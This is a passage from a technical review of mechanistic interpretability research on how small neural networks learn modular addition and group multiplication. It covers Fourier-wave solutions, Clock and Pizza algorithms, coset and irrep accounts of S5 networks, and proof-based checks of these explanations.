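Using more frequencies separates the correct answer more clearly from the others. He and colleagues measured this at p = 23 with 128 neurons and fixed weight sizes. The average cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ with eight and about $7 \times 10^{-15}$ with all 11. The spread of the phases also matters. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.1 that comes from giving every answer the same probability.

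A sine activation needs even fewer neurons. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that two sine neurons can add any fixed number of terms. The idea is easiest to see when each neuron also has a bias, a constant added to its input. Give the number s the weight 2πs/p in both neurons. Each neuron then receives the total angle of all the terms, and the sine ignores full turns by itself. A bias of a quarter turn makes the second neuron compute a cosine. Writing S for the sum of the terms, output weights of sin(2πj/p) and cos(2πj/p) give the score

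$$\sin\frac{2\pi S}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi j}{p} + \cos\frac{2\pi S}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi j}{p} = \cos\frac{2\pi(S-j)}{p},$$

which is highest at j = S modulo p. The same two neurons work for sums of any length. Without a bias, the quarter turn has to be divided among the terms, so the weights fit only one length. This solution also has a small lead, about 0.002 at p = 97, unless the output weights are large.

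ReLU is not periodic. For ReLU networks without a bias that use the same weights for every term, Huang and Li prove that adding m numbers exactly modulo p takes at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons. This lower bound grows linearly with m but is weak for short sums. It is negative for two terms, and for 1,000 terms modulo 97 it requires only 10 neurons. The bound does not show that a width proportional to m would be enough.

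Their other result about ReLU is that no network of this kind without a bias, whatever its width, can be exact at two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. For example, take p = 97 and compare a list of ten ones with a list of two ones. The network receives only a count of each number, so its input for the first list is five times its input for the second. Without a bias, every score is also multiplied by five, so the prediction stays the same, although the correct answers are 10 and 2. This argument does not hold for networks with a bias.

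Huang and Li saw a similar contrast in training. They trained networks on sums of 2 to 19 terms and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks remained almost perfectly accurate far beyond the training lengths, while the ReLU networks struggled even at those lengths and soon fell to chance on longer sums.

### Rules that no width can represent

Some networks cannot compute certain rules at any width. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) completely describe the limits of one such network in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*. Its inputs are the complex numbers $\omega^x$ and $\omega^y$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/p}$, and its single output should be $\omega^{f(x,y)}$ for a rule f. The activation is $z^d$ for a fixed whole number d. This function is holomorphic, meaning it is differentiable as a function of a complex variable.

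For d = 2, a neuron with weights u and v computes

$$(u\omega^x + v\omega^y)^2 = u^2\,\omega^{2x} + 2uv\,\omega^{x+y} + v^2\,\omega^{2y}.$$

These waves correspond to 2x, x + y and 2y, the three peaks in He and colleagues' formula. Extra neurons can change the amount of each wave in the output but cannot add a fourth wave. In general, an activation of degree d allows d + 1 waves. For small nonnegative m and n, the network can therefore represent mx + ny only if m + n = d. Addition needs degree 2, and x + 2y needs degree 3. Subtraction modulo 97 is the same as x + 96y, so it needs degree 97.

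The network cannot fit a rule outside this set, even on its training data. Kam and colleagues prove that the training loss then has a positive lower limit (up to a sampling error that shrinks with more data), however wide the network is. They tested 39 rules modulo 97 with five degrees and three random seeds each, for 585 runs. The theory predicted that 510 of these would fail, and all 510 did, with training accuracy at chance. Of the other 75, 74 succeeded quickly, and the last, for x + 5y at degree 6, succeeded with longer training. No run memorized its training set without generalizing, so grokking could not occur. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on difficult polynomials instead reached 100 percent training accuracy but performed poorly on the rest of the table.

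Part of this limit comes from the fixed input encoding. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own complex number for each input, it solved 38 of the 39 rules at every degree from 2 to 6, and only multiplication still failed. With any encoding, the network's table of outputs has rank at most d + 1, meaning it is a sum of at most d + 1 products, each of a function of x and a function of y. The table for multiplication, $\omega^{xy}$, has rank p, so a network of degree less than p − 1 cannot produce it exactly.

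This is consistent with the discrete-logarithm solution because the two networks encode their answers differently. A one-hot output has separate weights for each answer, so a network can turn a sum of exponents back into a product by relabeling the outputs. Kam and colleagues' network can't do this because it has a single output that must equal $\omega^{xy}$ itself.

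## Which algorithm do trained networks learn for modular addition?

Networks that learn modular addition from data usually use waves, as the hand-written solutions do. They represent x and y as angles at several frequencies, combine the angles, and give the highest score to the answer at which the waves line up. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about how a network combines the angles and about when two trained networks count as using different algorithms.

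### A transformer that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer. They trained the model, which had one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU neurons, on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113. It fitted the training set quickly, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

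According to their account, the network first turns x into cos θx and sin θx for a few frequencies, where θ = 2πk/p as before, and does the same for y. The attention layer and the neurons then compute

$$\cos\theta(x+y) = \cos\theta x\cos\theta y - \sin\theta x\sin\theta y,$$
$$\sin\theta(x+y) = \sin\theta x\cos\theta y + \cos\theta x\sin\theta y.$$

Finally, the output weights combine cos θ(x + y) and sin θ(x + y) with cos θj and sin θj to give cos θ(x + y − j), which is largest when j is the correct answer. The network sums these scores over its frequencies.

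This network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so the weights leading from the neurons to the scores should consist of ten waves. Fitting the weights with these ten waves left a remainder of less than 0.55 percent of their total size. In each of the ten directions, the predicted wave in x + y explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

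Patterns in the weights could be a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the other components were slightly harmful. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability. These tests are strong evidence about what the network computes, but weaker evidence about where the products of sines and cosines arise, which later became the point of dispute.

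### Progress before test accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the waves in x + y at the five frequencies (and a constant) to measure how well the general solution works by itself. For excluded loss, they removed those waves and measured how well the network did on its training examples.

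| Phase | Passes through the training set | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

A circuit here is the part of a network that performs a particular computation. During the middle phase, the network came to rely on the waves even for examples it had already memorized, though this was not visible in the test loss. Test accuracy rose suddenly later, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

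The measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on frequencies read from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this limitation as typical of progress measures and names grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would occur.

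### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with the same fixed attention weight at every position. Fixed attention can only add the vectors for x and y, so any multiplication has to come from the ReLU neurons.

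The second algorithm, the Pizza, starts from the midpoint between two points on a circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta x+\cos\theta y\\ \sin\theta x+\sin\theta y\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta(x-y)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta(x+y)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta(x+y)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the center, and the region around each line forms two opposite slices of the pizza. The line gives only half of the angle needed, so the network has to double it. Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The two algorithms give these scores at each frequency:

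$$\text{Clock: } \cos\theta(x+y-j), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\theta(x-y)}{2}\right|\cos\theta(x+y-j).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when x and y lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but the signal can still be very weak. Modulo 59 at frequency 1, the factor is only 0.027 for two numbers that differ by 29.

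Using several frequencies helps because each has different weak pairs. One of the fixed-attention networks relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For numbers that differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's input vectors to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for three circles. The network also formed fainter circles at twice the main frequencies. These work best for the pairs that the main circles handle worst, but they contributed little to the network's final predictions.

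Gradient symmetricity, one of two measures Zhong and colleagues proposed to tell the algorithms apart, compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for x and in the vector for y. The responses are the same in the Pizza because it adds the two vectors before doing anything else, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the response to a change in one vector depends on the other vector. Gradient symmetricity was 99 percent for their example with fixed attention and 33 percent for the one with ordinary attention.

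The other measure, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference x − y, divided by the score's standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts. The two examples had values of 0.17 and 0.85, and Zhong and colleagues treated values below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

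Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention looked like Pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention looked like Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to become Clocks. However, only about a third of the one-layer transformers had number vectors arranged in circles. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these cases for later study.

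### Why the activation must have an even part

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how little the exact shape of ReLU matters. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on the complete addition table modulo 23. They then replaced ReLU with other functions, without any further training:

| Activation after the swap | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no change) | 0.00000001 | 100% |
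| \|z\| | 0.000 | 100% |
| z² | 0.000 | 100% |
| z⁴ | 0.00003 | 100% |
| eᶻ | 0.0007 | 100% |
| z | 4.25 | 4.1% |
| z³ | 3.89 | 3.6% |

Guessing would be right 4.3 percent of the time. The activation functions that work all have an even part, which is the same for z and −z, and the two that fail have none. ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2, so its even part is |z|/2.

The odd part cancels for the same reason that a cube fails in the hand-written network. The trained network's phases are spread evenly around the circle, so each neuron has an approximate partner with input −z instead of z and nearly the same output weights. The odd parts of the two neurons cancel, while their |z| terms add.

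The even part also produces the correct angle. This network uses the same input weights for x and y, so z is cos(θ(x − y)/2) times a wave in θ(x + y)/2, as is the Pizza's midpoint. Squaring z or taking its absolute value makes that wave repeat twice as often, which doubles the angle to θ(x + y). The absolute value turns the factor in x − y into the one in the Pizza formula, and squaring turns it into the square of that factor. The squared network with shared weights is therefore closely related to Zhong and colleagues' Pizza, and both are weak for the same pairs.

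### Do Clocks and Pizzas really differ?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention learn the same algorithm. In all the designs they studied, each neuron's value before ReLU is well approximated by cos(θx + α) + cos(θy + β). Each pair (x, y) can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are these values for all the neurons of one frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if α = β in every neuron, the points lie in a flat disc, at the positions of the Pizza's midpoints. If α and β vary independently, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. In either case, the points cannot form the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum coincide.

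The proof depends on the approximation, which could in principle fail if attention multiplies the two inputs first. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore examined trained networks, starting with one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation within a frequency, and the points formed a disc. The supposed Clock network contained the midpoints used in the Pizza algorithm.

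They then trained 703 networks with one hidden layer, modulo 59, and recorded which pair (x, y) activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs clustered around x = y, as expected if α = β. The two distributions were almost the same, though the small difference was statistically significant. Networks without attention that added the vectors for x and y behaved similarly, but in those that joined the vectors end to end, the points formed a torus. In a further test of 100 runs for each design and depth, a program counted the loops in these shapes to distinguish discs (none), circles (one) and tori (two). The first layers again mostly formed discs, except in the networks that joined the vectors, where they formed tori.

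These results are good evidence against the view that ordinary attention leads to a Clock inside the network. They are weaker evidence that Clocks never occur, since all the networks used one modulus and the analysis of the 703 networks assumed that each neuron receives two simple waves. The results can be consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that products of sines and cosines describe most neurons well, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, and ReLU can create such products from a plain sum. Their claim that two of the four attention heads also compute products is harder to reconcile with the new results.

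Zhong and colleagues' two examples still differ in their outputs, since finding a disc in both does not change their very different distance irrelevance. But this measure describes a pattern in the scores and cannot identify the mechanism behind it. For example, Gromov's hand-written weights use separate random phases for x and y, which give the useful wave the same height for every pair, so a wide network produces the Clock's scores without any attention. It is therefore safer to use "Clock" and "Pizza" as names for two patterns of scores than for two algorithms.

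### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground at a more general level. Its five authors, who all also worked on the geometry paper, compare trained networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

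A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. For a neuron of frequency 17 modulo 59, moving 7 places along the number line shifts the neuron's wave by only 1/59 of a cycle, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. If the neuron responds strongly to a number c, it responds almost as strongly to c − 7 and c + 7, and a little less to c − 14 and c + 14. These numbers form an approximate coset. Neurons of other frequencies group the numbers differently. The correct answer gets the highest score because it belongs to the active approximate coset at every frequency.

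McCracken and colleagues also ask how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, each adding a cosine of height 1 to the scores. They prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For p = 113, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. The number grows with the logarithm of p, although a network can succeed using fewer frequencies with a smaller lead.

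In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically for both prime and composite moduli, in transformers with either kind of attention and in networks without attention. The exception was the simplest design, with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which used about p/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own vectors for the numbers greatly reduced the number of frequencies.

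The prediction about the number of frequencies is the most testable part of this work. The abstract algorithm is so broad that almost any network of single-frequency ReLU neurons fits it. McCracken and colleagues say that Clock and Pizza circuits could both be versions of it, so two networks could both fit it and still work differently in detail.

### Does training find Gromov's weights?

Gromov reported that gradient descent finds weights similar to those he constructed. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), a theoretical study of modular addition in two-layer networks, describes his weights only as a construction compatible with grokking, which leaves open whether training reaches them. The strength of the evidence depends on the set-up and on how close a match one requires.

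The network that He and colleagues trained comes very close to the version of Gromov's solution in which x and y share their weights. Its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies modulo 23, and the weights of the neurons they examined followed nearly perfect cosine waves. The phases were evenly spread, the output phases were twice the input phases, and the waves had nearly equal heights. But the network was wide and trained on the whole addition table.

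Networks trained on part of the table can be less tidy. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60 percent of the table modulo 31. On average, a first-layer neuron's strongest frequency made up only 67 percent of the strength of its input waves, compared with 100 percent for a pure wave. A sum of waves in x + y − j explained 57 percent of the variance in the scores. Used alone, that sum classified every withheld pair correctly, so it captures the rule. The part of the scores that the sum did not explain differed between runs, which suggests that it is mostly leftover noise and not a second algorithm.

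Sager and colleagues also checked for the Pizza algorithm and did not find it, with distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. Their networks have separate input weights for x and y, and the networks' output scores hardly depend on x − y, as Gromov's construction and the torus result would both suggest.

### How the learning rule shapes the circuit

Two networks can perform the same computation with very different numbers of neurons, and Sager and colleagues show that the number depends on the learning rule. They define the learning rule as the method that computes a learning signal for each neuron, together with the optimizer that turns the signal into weight changes. They call the size of a neuron's signal its credit. In ordinary training with Adam, a widely used optimizer, some neurons receive much less credit than others. About 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons go nearly unused, and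 the circuit is as concentrated as if 154 neurons contributed equally.

Sager and colleagues then gave all the neurons in the layer the same amount of credit at each step, without changing the direction of any neuron's signal. This raised the effective number of neurons from 154 to 254. The networks still used waves in x + y − j, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Even when they introduced equal credit after the network had generalized, the computation spread across nearly the whole layer within 300 passes, and test accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

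The circuit becomes concentrated because neurons that receive little credit shrink when weight decay outweighs their learning signal. To test this, Sager and colleagues adjusted only each neuron's decay and left the learning signals alone, and the circuit spread just as widely. When they equalized credit but scaled each neuron's decay by the same factor, the circuit stayed concentrated. Seven of eight other optimizers gave concentrated circuits. The exception was Nero, which adjusts the signal for each neuron separately and uses no weight decay.

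The distributed circuit withstands the random loss of neurons better, but the concentrated one keeps at least 90 percent test accuracy after losing the least important 62 percent of its neurons, compared with 20 percent for the distributed one. The concentrated circuit also learns subtraction faster, in 640 passes instead of 1,540, largely by using its idle neurons. Some standard set-ups already produce a widely distributed circuit. This happened in a transformer trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the learning signal, as long as the decay did not apply to the network's normalization parameters.

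## What do networks learn when the group is not commutative?

Networks trained on non-commutative groups learn neurons that each respond to both one irrep and the cosets of one subgroup. One early explanation was that these networks multiply matrices, and a competing one was that they test membership in cosets. The two explanations overlap more than they first seemed to, but the best attempt to combine them accounts for only about half of the networks tested.

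### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described for modular addition. To find ab, which here means doing a and then b, the network takes three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irrep.
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score

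$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr is the trace and $\chi_\rho$ is the character of the irrep.

The correct answer always gets the highest score. In a finite group, repeating any element enough times gives the identity, so some power of its matrix is the identity matrix and the matrix's eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. The trace of a d × d matrix is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so here it is at most d, with equality only for the identity matrix. When c = ab, the element $abc^{-1}$ is the identity and the score is d. No other answer ties with it if the irrep assigns a different matrix to every element. The sign irrep of $S_5$ assigns the same matrix to all 60 even permutations, so 60 answers tie for the top score.

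For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos θ(x + y − j), the familiar sum of waves.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, $S_5$, $S_6$ and $A_5$. For each group, they trained a network with one hidden layer four times and a one-layer transformer four times. They analyzed one network in the most detail, which had 128 ReLU neurons and was trained on 40 percent of the Cayley table of $S_5$.

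$S_5$ has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. This network used two of them, the sign irrep and a four-dimensional one called the standard irrep. The characters of these two explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest of the variation lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Seven neurons responded to the sign irrep, 119 to the standard irrep, and two were never active. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 from guessing. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

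The evidence is weakest for the multiplication itself. In the sign irrep, each matrix is a single number, s or t, equal to 1 or −1, and four neurons are enough to multiply them:

$$\text{ReLU}(s+t)+\text{ReLU}(-s-t)-\text{ReLU}(s-t)-\text{ReLU}(t-s) = 2st.$$

Chughtai and colleagues found these neurons in the weights. They expected the standard irrep to work similarly but did not show how its neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Only 11 percent of the variance in those neurons' activity matched ρ(ab), while 77 percent matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone.

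The choice of irreps varied across 50 runs on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most runs used two irreps, but some used more, and transformers generally used fewer than the simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer irreps of low dimension, but such a preference could not explain why the two four-dimensional irreps differed so much in frequency.

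### Testing cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign irrep. In their account, neurons test whether the product $ab$ belongs to a particular coset, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that send 1 to 5.

The product sends 1 to 5 if a sends 1 to some object m and b sends that same m to 5. An example by Stander and colleagues shows how a neuron can check this:

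| Object m | Weight for a, if a sends 1 to m | Weight for b, if b sends m to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two weights cancel exactly when m is the same for a and b, so the sum is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 5. When the sum is positive, the neuron activates and its output weights lower the scores of all answers that send 1 to 5 relative to the others. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron stays inactive in half of the cases in which ab sends 1 elsewhere. Another neuron with all its input signs reversed can detect those cases. $S_5$ has 25 questions of the form "does ab send i to j?", and together their answers identify the product.

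This neuron uses two subgroups, the permutations that leave 1 in place and those that leave 5 in place. Its weights for a are constant on cosets of the first subgroup, and its weights for b are constant on cosets of the second. The two subgroups are conjugate, meaning that relabeling the objects turns one into the other. The same method works with smaller subgroups, and some neurons used one with 20 elements. A neuron that uses the subgroup of even permutations can only distinguish even products from odd ones.

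Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 in $S_5$ and 1,455 in $S_6$) for the one whose cosets best matched its input weights. They measured the match by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the overall variance, which gives 0 when the weights are constant on every coset. This ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2 percent of neurons, and below a millionth for the vast majority of those. When they removed the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two.

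### One product in S₃

The product of a = (1 2) and b = (1 2 3) is (1 3), as the matrices for $S_3$ showed earlier. In the irrep account, the network computes the 2 × 2 matrix of this product and compares it with each answer. For the answer (1 3), the comparison gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \bar\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \bar\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

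with trace 2. For (1 2), it gives a matrix with $\bar\omega$ and ω on the diagonal, whose trace is −1.

In the coset account, the network checks where the product sends each object. Suppose the weights for a are 0, 2 and −2 when m is 1, 2 and 3, and the weights for b are their negatives. Since a sends 1 to 2, it contributes 2 to every question about object 1:

- For "does ab send 1 to 1?", b sends 3 to 1 and contributes 2. The sum is 4, so the answer is no.
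- For "does ab send 1 to 2?", b sends 1 to 2 and contributes 0. The sum is 2, so the answer is again no.
- For "does ab send 1 to 3?", b sends 2 to 3 and contributes −2. The sum is 0, so the answer is yes.

With the sign-reversed neurons included, the same method shows that 2 goes to 2 and 3 goes to 1. The network can then score each answer by counting the objects that it sends to the same place as ab:

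| Answer c | Trace | Objects sent to the same place |
|---|---|---|
| (1 3), correct | 2 | 3 |
| identity | 0 | 1 |
| (1 2 3) | 0 | 1 |
| (1 3 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (1 2) | −1 | 0 |
| (2 3) | −1 | 0 |

### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

The count in the table is always one more than the trace. We can see why by writing each permutation as a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if it sends i to j, and zeros elsewhere. The nine entries of the matrix for ab are the answers to the nine coset questions. A change of coordinates splits these matrices into the trivial irrep, which contributes 1 to every trace, and the two-dimensional irrep. In $S_5$, the 25 coset questions likewise correspond to the trivial and standard irreps.

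In the standard irrep, the matrix ρ(ab) determines which cosets contain ab, and those cosets determine ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity almost exactly, but this is expected under either account of how the network works. In one account the network multiplies matrix entries, and in the other it checks whether two weights cancel.

Other subgroups are related to irreps in a similar way. Stander and colleagues prove that a function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere contains only certain irreps, which depend on the subgroup. This explains why networks built from coset tests also produce scores that correlate with characters. The relation is not one-to-one, since $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and only seven irreps.

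The input weights provide better evidence, because each account leaves part of their pattern unexplained. A neuron could combine the 16 matrix entries of the standard irrep in almost any way, and its weights for a would then usually take 120 different values. In trained neurons, these weights take only a few values, one for each coset, which the irrep account does not predict. The coset account does not explain why trained neurons concentrate on single irreps, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several. For example, the 12 permutations in $S_5$ that rearrange 1, 2 and 3 among themselves and 4 and 5 among themselves form a subgroup. Apart from a constant, the function that is 1 on this subgroup and 0 elsewhere is 44 percent standard irrep and 56 percent a five-dimensional one. Stander and colleagues could not explain why neurons concentrate on single irreps, but He and colleagues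 later proved that training leads to this under certain conditions.

Stander and colleagues also altered the trained networks to test whether they used cosets. Exchanging the input weights for a and b reduced accuracy to 1 percent. Reversing the signs of either set alone reduced it to zero, while reversing both had no effect. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100 percent and lowered the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They considered this result particularly hard to explain without cosets.

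In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions on a network trained on addition modulo 53. This group has no useful cosets because 53 is prime, but the results went in the same direction. The interventions are consistent with the coset account but do not support it over other accounts. The absolute value helps in both networks because only the even part of ReLU matters, as in He and colleagues' network for modular addition.

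Neurons that test the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was close to zero for neurons that only used conjugate subgroups, although many of them shared an irrep. Stander and colleagues take this as evidence that the network works with cosets. However, different entries of an irrep's matrices are uncorrelated across the group, so neurons that compute different entries could produce the same pattern.

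Informal tests posted on a forum in June 2026 compared networks trained on two groups of 104 elements, chosen to distinguish the accounts because they have identical characters but different subgroups. The networks' activity gave no information about the cosets beyond what the irreps in use already gave. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because the tests covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same, while the neurons Stander and colleagues studied rely mostly on subgroups that are not normal. The networks also learned one group about twice as fast as the other. Neither account predicts this difference, since both describe only the finished network.

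### A structure that combines both

Wu and colleagues found that the trained neurons are built from sets of vectors, called ρ-sets, that an irrep's matrices only rearrange. For the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$, the three corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection in the group moves corners to corners. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions also form a ρ-set. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights are built from a ρ-set if and only if the weights belong to a single irrep and are constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

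The structure also describes how the neurons work together. For the standard irrep, the circuit consists of the 25 coset tests, with the added condition that all of them use the same list of values $v_1, \dots, v_5$. Up to a constant and an overall scale, the score of an answer c is then

$$\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big(v_{a(i)} - v_{b^{-1}(c(i))}\big).$$

Here a(i) is the object that a sends i to, and $b^{-1}(c(i))$ is the object that b sends to c(i). If c = ab, these are the same object for every i, so the score is 0. For any other c, if the five values are all different, some differences are nonzero. The differences add to zero because both terms run through the same five values, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. In the $S_3$ example with the values 0, 2 and −2, the correct answer scores 0 and the others score −2 or −4.

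This argument fills a gap in how both earlier accounts explained ReLU. A single neuron can't distinguish a zero sum from a negative one, but the full set of tests can, so the network does not need a sign-reversed copy of each neuron. The circuit never multiplies two matrices, even though its weights come from an irrep.

The ρ-set account also suggests why networks learn some irreps more often than others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The standard irrep's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional irrep also reverses the vectors whenever the permutation is odd, so its smallest ρ-set contains those five vectors and their opposites, and its circuit needs at least 100 of the 128 available neurons. Wu and colleagues report that how often each irrep appeared in Chughtai and colleagues'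 experiments follows the order of the irreps' smallest ρ-set sizes, but not of their dimensions.

### Checking an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove that trained networks are accurate. They use the trained weights to construct an idealized network that follows the ρ-set description exactly. In the idealized network, the correct answer's score beats the next highest by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of elements of $S_5$, so they only need to calculate the margin once. They then calculate, for each pair, a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must get that pair right. The share of such pairs is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

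A high bound of this kind is harder to get by accident than a successful ablation. An ablation shows that the network needs some component, which several explanations may predict, as in the experiment modulo 53. In the proof, everything the explanation leaves out counts as possible error, so a high bound means that the explanation describes the weights closely enough to guarantee the right answers. Running the network on every pair would also establish its accuracy, but it takes longer and requires no understanding of the weights.

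For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an average accuracy of 100 percent. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The average bound over all 100 was 50.4 percent. Wu and colleagues also report an average bound of 91.7 percent for the 55 networks that seemed to fit their description. This average excludes the networks in which they had found deviations.

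Wu and colleagues identified two kinds of deviation. In some networks, neurons that should share one list of values had different lists. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some of the required pairs of vectors had no neuron. They suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, but they have not worked out how.

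A similar proof based only on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network. This does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Stander and colleagues had not specified the exact values on each coset or the output weights, so the calculation had to use worst-case values for them. All the networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons. For those where the ρ-set proof failed, it is still unexplained how the neurons combine to produce the right answer.

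## Why does gradient descent arrive at Fourier features?

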